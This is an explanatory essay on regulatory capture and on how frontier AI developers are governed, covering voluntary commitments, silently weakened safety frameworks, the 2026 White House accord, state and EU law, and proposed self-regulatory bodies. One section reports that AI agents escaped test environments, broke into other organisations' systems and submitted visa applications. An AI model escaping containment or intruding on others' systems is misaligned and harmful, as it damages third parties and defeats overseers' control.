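On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter flying along a route beside Reagan National Airport hit a regional jet that was about to land, killing 67 people. The helicopter was above the route's altitude limit, but the route's design left little room for error, because it could bring a helicopter within about 75 feet vertically of an airliner approaching one of the runways.

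In records the FAA already had, NTSB investigators found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when helicopters and airliners near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically, or about 13 a day. In 85 of those cases they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. In January 2026 the NTSB faulted the FAA for putting the route so close to the runway's approach path, failing to review the route or the data regularly, and failing to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. It also criticised air traffic controllers' heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid one another.

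Before the 1974 Dulles crash, a warning did not reach the crew who needed it. By 2025, the FAA had thousands of warnings but did not recognize the pattern in them. The FAA also ran air traffic control, so it was responsible for judging its own work.

### Two examiners for the same bank

Disasters make it hard to tell whether a regulator is lenient or just unlucky. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found a better test in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), comparing state and federal examiners of the same banks. Many American banks with a state licence alternate between the two. The law sets the rotation, so a bank can't choose the more lenient examiner, and its troubles don't determine which one comes. Both examiners apply the same rules and grade the bank from 1 (best) to 5.

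Federal examiners lowered a bank's grade almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners reversed some of those downgrades. When federal examiners were in charge, the same banks reported more bad loans and held more capital. Banks failed more often in states where federal and state grades differed more, which suggests that the state examiners were too lenient rather than the federal examiners too strict.

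Agarwal and his colleagues found no support for the usual account of capture, in which an examiner goes easy on a bank that might hire him. State examiners gave more weight to the local economy than federal examiners did, and some of the difference between them was related to their agencies' resources. A state official may spare a weak bank because its customers need loans, which harms depositors and taxpayers elsewhere even if no one is corrupt. The study is good evidence that public regulators differ in independence even under identical rules, and fairly good evidence that the cause is often politics rather than personal gain.

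### Is the problem delegation and money?

Defenders of public regulation reply that such failures come from delegating the work to companies and underfunding the agencies, and that the remedy is more public authority. The staffing figures for the FAA and the MMS support this view. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the certification work itself. American airlines were then carrying more than 900 million passengers a year, so this would have cost about $2 a passenger, assuming the agency could find enough qualified engineers.

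The reply is persuasive for the original approval of MCAS, because an FAA engineer with time to study the whole system would have had a good chance of asking about the single sensor. It is less persuasive for the months after the first crash, because the FAA by then had its own estimate of the danger. It fails for the collision over Washington, where the agency had delegated nothing to industry and already had the data. The Federal Reserve also had full legal powers over Silicon Valley Bank and used them too slowly.

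Another reason delegation can't be the whole explanation is that the FAA was already delegating most of its certification work in 2004, and flying became much safer over the following decade. Delegation seems most dangerous when the company alone decides what is new enough to deserve the regulator's attention.

Stigler's followers can also argue that thin budgets and heavy delegation are themselves signs of capture. Manufacturers strongly supported a law that pushed the FAA to delegate more, which the President signed on 5 October 2018, less than four weeks before the Lion Air crash. If an industry can get Congress to weaken an agency, any added money and authority may not last.

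None of these cases shows that an industry body would have done better. Boeing knew more about MCAS than the FAA did, but governments grounded the MAX. Oil companies had 17 years to make their voluntary drilling practice work before the government made it compulsory. No airline association could have moved an Army helicopter route.

### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

American law long tried to protect some regulators from politics by limiting the President's power to fire them. The FTC's five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic commissioner because keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his power to do so by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*,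 overruling a 1935 precedent.

The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, who must be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf. An agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases or sues companies, which covers most of what a regulator does. The ruling directly concerned only the FTC, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks it almost certainly applies to FERC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission too. The Court had already let the President remove members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission while their cases continued (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He had also fired a member of the NRC in June 2025.

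| Agency | Before the ruling | After the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, FDA, offshore safety bureau | President could remove the head at will | No change |
| FTC | President needed a cause | President can remove members at will |
| FERC, NRC, SEC, Consumer Product Safety Commission | By law or long practice, President needed a cause | President can probably remove members at will |
| NTSB | President needed a cause | Uncertain, since it mostly investigates and recommends |
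| Federal Reserve Board | President needed a cause | President still needs a cause |

The ruling changes little for aircraft and medicines, because their regulators built their safety records under heads whom a President could already dismiss. It matters more for nuclear plants, the power grid and brokers, where a commission also supervises or backs up an industry body. In a separate case on the same day, the Court protected the Federal Reserve, citing its "distinct historical tradition".

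Supporters of the ruling can use Stigler's argument. He thought preaching to captured commissioners was useless and only a change in their political support would change their behaviour. A President who can fire commissioners can change their behaviour quickly, and voters know whom to blame. The majority also said that commissioners independent of the President often just become more obedient to Congress. But a company that wants a lenient regulator now needs to persuade one office instead of several commissioners with staggered terms, and a commissioner who finds a fault in a favoured company's product has less protection from dismissal.

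Congress can still slow a President down by requiring a minimum number of members, or a supermajority, before a commission can act, as the Congressional Research Service suggests in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Such rules guard against hasty decisions of any kind, so they could also stop a commission from acting in an emergency. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, looks for independence in the private board of a supervised self-regulatory organization, which the President couldn't dismiss. However, a supervisor under political control could still veto the board's rules.

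### How to tell capture from ignorance

The FAA could turn its alternating weeks into a proper experiment. It would randomly assign design reviews to its own engineers or to a manufacturer's representatives, and a second team, perhaps from Europe's regulator, would repeat some of the reviews without knowing who had done them first. If the company's representatives missed more faults, delegation would be the problem. If the FAA's engineers missed just as many, the agency would need better expertise, and ending delegation wouldn't help. Capture would show up later, when managers waived faults that FAA engineers had found, especially for the largest companies.

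The effect of political control will take longer to measure. Researchers could compare the NRC, FERC and the SEC with the Federal Reserve, which kept its protection. They could look at how long each agency takes to act on a serious warning and whether politically connected firms get gentler treatment. President Trump began removing commissioners more than a year before the ruling, so the comparison would have to start in 2024 or earlier.

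## What AI developers have promised and what the law requires of them

No American agency licenses AI models the way the FAA certifies aircraft. Since 2023, frontier developers have instead made public promises about safety, and California, New York and the European Union have begun to turn some of those promises into law.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments at the White House. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations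 covering the same issues came into force.

The promises from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 were more specific. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), twenty companies agreed to decide in advance how much risk would be intolerable, and not to build or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. They also promised to publish safety frameworks, but eight had not done so by late 2025.

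### Did companies keep the 2023 promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal its model. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

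The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on guarding model weights, where 11 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right because none of the other five companies scored more than two-thirds.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government.

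A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a promise, so these scores don't show that companies broke nearly half of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security could score zero because it kept the details secret to protect against theft. Other scores are too generous. Companies that make no audio or images automatically passed the questions about labelling AI-generated content. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study is stronger evidence that outsiders can't tell whether companies kept their promises, since the White House had set up no way to check.

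The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. As with Responsible Care, membership may not be the cause of the difference. The Forum's members are among the largest developers, while some of the other companies hardly train models of their own and so had less to report.

### Frameworks that companies can rewrite

In a safety framework, an AI developer sets out what would make it hold back a model. The developer lists the abilities that would be too dangerous without extra safeguards, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and explains how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

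Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. But they also found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the companies' voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of six aspects of governance and "strained" on the other two. It rates the FDA's oversight of medical AI as adequate or strong on five of the six. Those ratings are the researchers' judgements about design and don't measure harm.

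Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve framework revisions by seven companies. For each change that altered what a company had to do, Zhu checked whether a reader of the company's own announcement or list of changes would learn about it. Where a company had published such an account, readers would not have learned about 64% of the changes. The accounts described just over half of these only in general terms, without saying what had changed or in which direction, and omitted the rest. The table shows the most recent large revision at six of the companies.

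| Revision | Changes | Weakened, removed or moved to another document | Strengthened | New | Not clearly disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
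| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. Counting the 173 new commitments that companies added as changes lowers that share to just under half. Companies failed to clearly disclose 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

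Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. A later version mentions only "historical rates", though the company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models. The next version of its policy left outside testing to the company's discretion, and its list of twelve changes did not mention this. Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of its seven policy revisions, but not for the largest.

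A weaker commitment isn't always a mistake, because a company may learn that an old test doesn't work. The study is also limited because Zhu was the only person who judged the changes, and Claude models did the first round of coding and the later checks even though their maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies studied. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, the main results changed by only a few points.

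INPO writes the standards that nuclear operators have to meet, and the card networks wrote the security standard for shops. An AI developer writes its own framework, so it could lower a standard it was about to miss. It may also feel pressure to do so when a rival lowers its standards.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made both the 2023 and the 2024 commitments, did not sign.

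According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
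3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards for AI safety.

The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, mentioned "consequences" for companies that fall short, but Gold and Talcott (2026) noted in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that the accord raised questions about enforcement. The accord leaves room for a later law. Rugaber and colleagues quote its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

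David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. His reason was the externality argument that the public bears the harm from developers' unsafe decisions.

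Large banks already have layers like these, but the layers didn't keep Silicon Valley Bank's managers within limits set by the bank's own board. The fourth layer could still help. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, such a warning should also reach board members who are independent of the executives.

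The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
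| End of 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and review whether it is keeping to the accord |

The dates make these promises easier to check than those of 2023, but the promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have any minimum standards for the auditor to apply.

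*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report on the meeting published in The Jerusalem Post, doesn't name any auditors. Outside evaluators already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is unclear whether they count as auditors under the accord. The accord has auditors report to the company's board. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators also publish detailed reports at least every three months, and that developers have no power to block the reports.

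### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning a joint body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would set safety standards without government oversight. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modeled their planned standards authority for frontier AI on FINRA. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. In late September it was still only a plan. The companies were considering candidates for chief executive and had not said how the authority would enforce its standards.

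The companies had first wanted federal oversight. The administration circulated a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organisation for makers of the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The draft did not win enough support inside the administration.

Without that order, the authority would resemble FINRA less than its founders intended. No agency would approve its rules, and an AI developer could decline to join, as brokers once could with the NASD.

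### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

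The law therefore makes a company's own promises enforceable, but only until the company changes them. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. Zhu points out that the company can meet this duty with a general explanation that doesn't list what changed, and wants the law to require a list of every significant change. Companies failed to clearly disclose 60% of their changes in three revisions before the law took effect, and 67% in five revisions afterward. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but they don't suggest that it has made companies more open.

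New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

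Fines of this size alone are unlikely to influence a large developer. In September OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion, and the largest fine for a single violation in California is about 0.003% of that. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might cost it more in lost customers and investors.

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies that make the most powerful ones must test them, protect them from theft, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Many developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, though Meta declined when the code came out. According to Zhu, signatories must reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year and send the EU's AI Office each update within five business days, along with an account of how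 and why the framework changed.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine its maker up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

The table compares the main regimes.

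| Regime | Main duties | Largest penalty | Can officials block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Four layers of control and auditing | None | No |
| California | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | $3 million for a repeat violation | No |
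| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, within the EU |

### What Washington has and hasn't done

The federal government has mostly tried to limit AI regulation. In December 2025 the White House executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and told the Attorney General to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade the courts to strike those laws down.

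In June 2026 Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had said 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Developers can refuse, and the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a release, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. An American company can therefore release a new model even if officials think it is unsafe, a freedom that drug companies lost in 1938.

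Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill in September 2025 that is closer to drug regulation. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release, and would fine those that didn't at least $1 million a day. Congress has not passed it.

In October 2026 Trump created a task force he calls the Super Intelligence Force, which later set the accord's deadlines. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Since the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President can dismiss both at will. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter in mid-October. It has 120 days to report, so its report would be due in mid-February 2027 if the count began with the charter.

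### How each regime responded when AI agents got loose

During 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments, and some of them broke into other organisations' systems. The companies disclosed incidents themselves, which counts in favour of self-regulation, although outsiders can't tell whether they disclosed every incident. The accord's clause about models that hack other systems came after these disclosures.

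The federal task force first acted after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By contrast, within 20 days of the Colonial Pipeline attack, the TSA used powers granted by Congress to make incident reporting compulsory.

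On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over a July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. California's new reporting rules may not cover a break-in that hurts nobody, because most of the incidents that a developer must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe. New York's law was not yet in force.

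By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into both companies as soon as that month.

The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents. However, the exemption doesn't apply to tests in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world test once the agents reached other people's computers, but the companies never meant to test them there. If the companies win that argument, the Commission could still restrict a finished model but would have little power over the tests in which these agents escaped.

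## Which of the three models fits AI?

The leaders of the largest AI developers now ask for regulation but disagree about who should do it. Baird (2026) argues in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that their warnings should end the debate about whether government needs to act, because industries don't typically lobby for their own regulation. But aviation companies lobbied for it in the 1920s, and Stigler thought industries often sought regulation to keep out competitors. The developers may be right about the danger and still prefer a regulator that suits them.

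### Letting developers police themselves

Supporters of self-regulation fear that government approval would slow American developers while Chinese ones caught up. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American systems. David Sacks blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

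A short review would cause less delay than this suggests. If every American model waited 30 days for testing before release, and its developer trained the next model in the meantime, each model would reach customers 30 days late, but the delays wouldn't add up from one model to the next. A review as long as the MAX-7's would delay each model by almost a decade.

Developers have also shown some restraint without a law requiring it. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) points out that in April 2026 Anthropic judged its most capable model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 cases in its internal review of sensitive uses since 2019, and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley,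 thinks the companies mainly lack an outsider who checks that they followed their own procedures.

*Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that Congress is slow and recent Supreme Court rulings have made it easier to challenge an agency's rules, so much of AI regulation in the near future will be self-regulation, whether or not that is the best option.

Competition is the main threat to voluntary restraint. Thomas reports that Anthropic dropped an earlier safety guarantee, explaining that it made little sense to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". He adds that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by spending less time on safety tests before release. A developer that waits can lose customers, and then the investors who would have funded its next model.

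### A regulator that can stop a release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June 2026 for qualified outsiders to test every frontier model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed, much as the FAA inspects aircraft before they enter service, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, also wants an office that can block a release. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until a new cabinet agency is in place.

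Some advocates of regulation also want developers to pay for the harm they cause. Thomas doubts that this would prevent catastrophes, because a developer may be unable to pay for one and a court can't undo the damage. Insurance has a similar limit, since the pool of private American nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. Liability can therefore support a power to stop a release but can't replace it.

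The government has already used such a power without settled rules. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company temporarily disabled both models. OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the demands excessive, and informal negotiations ended the restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) notes that it was still unclear who should make such decisions or what evidence should trigger them.

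Critics doubt that a federal agency would use this power well. The law professor Kevin Frazier argues that government has less AI expertise than developers and moves too slowly to keep up with them (abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). Gadinis adds that since *Trump v. Slaughter* a new agency would answer to the President, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

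Presidential control is a weakness, but the FAA and the FDA have long worked under it. The export controls show that a President can already stop a model without a new agency, so a law that set out the grounds and procedure for doing so would leave him less discretion than he has now.

Gadinis would rather copy the board that writes international accounting standards. Its members work full time, have no ties to accounting firms and are paid by a foundation they don't control. Securities regulators can veto appointments to the board but not its standards. But the standards have force because more than 140 jurisdictions require them by law. An AI board would need similar legal backing, as well as auditors less willing to defer to their clients than Enron's were.

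### Four designs for an AI self-regulatory organisation

Supporters of a supervised SRO want to use developers' expertise without letting them make the final decisions. Thomas proposed such a body in April 2026, and Google published its own version in June in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, set out a similar plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop another, and Thomas published a fuller design at the end of July.

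| | Hassabis | Google | Treasury plan | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers whose models pass thresholds on ability tests | At first, developers of models trained with 10²⁶ calculations | Makers of top models, details undecided | At first, developers of models trained with 10²⁶ calculations |
| Main duty | Share models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first | Follow their own safety frameworks and have yearly audits | Undecided | Pass safety tests before using a model, even internally |
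| Supervisor | Federal government, agency not named | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, among others | SEC | New agency within the Commerce Department |
| Who pays | Mostly the industry | The industry | Undecided | Compute providers, through a levy |

Under Hassabis's plan, the body would test models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every three months. Developers would help write them at first, but the body would later create tests that developers hadn't seen, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Models from start-ups and universities below the frontier would be exempt.

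Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio saw the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise timetable for making them compulsory. The timetable matters because the offshore drilling industry's safety practice stayed voluntary for 17 years, until the Deepwater Horizon exploded. Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he hoped to have the new body working before the end of 2026, but he gave no date for making the tests compulsory.

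Google's version would require less of developers at the start. Until the body writes its own standards, auditors would check each year whether a company had followed the company's own safety framework. They would review a predefined set of documents, the company could correct problems before the report became final, and the report would go to the body in confidence. Responsible Care's auditors also checked procedures instead of results, with no clear effect on emissions or accidents. Google's version would move to audits of the models themselves once the standards existed.

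The Treasury plan would also give Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, a larger role in setting the standards. Claims Journal reported in July that officials had not decided what the tests would cover, how to fund the body or what the SEC would do. By September, Gadinis was describing the supervisor as a Treasury official, and the draft order for an AI self-regulatory organisation had stalled.

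### How Thomas would build one

Thomas's design is the most detailed, and much of it is meant to stop developers from controlling their own regulator. The supervisor would decide which companies must belong, because existing members would have an interest in setting the criteria to suit themselves. It would start with a threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations and later switch to a test of abilities. The switch would need to come soon because, according to *Beyond Training*, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training calculations in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that does more computing each time it answers a question.

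Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors together instead of each holding a seat, which would make it harder for one company to push through rules that favour it. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. The supervisor could veto a candidate, but only the board could remove a sitting member.

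The supervisor could order the SRO to propose a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and could write the rule itself if the proposal was inadequate. FERC can order the power companies' SRO to propose a rule but can't write one itself, while the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules. DeMarzo and colleagues' theory suggests that Thomas is right to want both powers, because an SRO polices its members properly only when it expects the government to step in if it doesn't.

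The SRO's own staff would examine developers' work, from choosing training data to monitoring released models. A company could appeal a decision to the board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court. The SRO would handle lighter penalties, such as extra tests, while the supervisor could suspend a model or impose large fines.

Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, which Congress won't pay civil servants. He would fund the SRO through a levy on companies that rent out computing power, and they would pass the cost on to all their customers. If a dozen developers split the bill equally instead, each would supply more than 8% of the budget and could use that as leverage.

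The supervisor is the weakest part of the design. Thomas would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) also proposes strengthening. But Kahn reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. Developers would have little reason to fear intervention from an agency with such unstable leadership.

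### Should one private body have so much power?

The Cato Institute warns against copying FINRA, because a body that writes standards, investigates companies and punishes them will attract ever closer federal control. It would prefer several specialised bodies, each under an agency that already understands the relevant danger. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. These bodies would write and run tests. An agency would either make any decision to suspend a model or shut a developer out of the market, or review that decision before it took effect.

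Specialists might well notice dangers that a general regulator would miss. But a single model can write malicious software and give advice about biological viruses, so its developer would have to satisfy several bodies. It is also unclear which existing agency would watch for a company losing control of its AI. Cato would leave questions that don't fit one field to CAISI, so this plan depends on the same weak agency as Thomas's.

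Morgan, of the Washington Legal Foundation, thinks the appointments argument against FINRA would also rule out a similar body for AI. A trial judge rejected that argument in April 2026, but higher courts haven't settled the question.

Thomas addresses the related delegation objection by having the supervisor approve every rule. The appointments objection is harder for him because he wants a board that the President can't dismiss. The more the board acts like a federal regulator, the more likely a court is to treat its members as federal officers, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the President could probably dismiss them. Cato's plan mostly avoids this problem by leaving coercion to agencies, but that keeps coercion under the President's control.

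### Secrets, money and access

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* accepts that a body like FINRA could work but lists three problems that FINRA has never faced. A report on how a model breaks into computer systems could itself be a security secret. A body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Other countries may hesitate to accept standards from an American body that American companies fund.

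Access is a more immediate problem. Developers now decide for each release which evaluators see their models, and an independent examiner can't assess what a developer withholds. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic show that this is a problem even when the company cooperates.

The Council's three writers, who include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, compare industry funding to borrowers paying for their own credit ratings. They want the work of defining a safe model to be funded without industry money, and would have developers pay for shared testing equipment instead. This may be stricter than necessary. A fixed-rate industry levy could work like Gujarat's common pool if no developer could choose its examiner or threaten the budget.

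Even an honest body might cover too few issues. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google's plan helps define what counts as an AI problem. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the public to distrust a body that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. But a body that took on all these issues would find it harder to stay expert in any of them, and elected governments are better placed to decide most of them.

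### Would the rules keep out smaller rivals?

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers don't. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, warns against locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors. He would accept an SRO only as one part of AI regulation.

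Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, so the cost of compliance won't keep anyone out. That is true of the largest models but less so of models near his threshold. If a chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations costs about $140 million. If tests and audits cost the developer $20 million, they would add 14% to the cost of that model, but only 1% to the cost of a $2 billion one.

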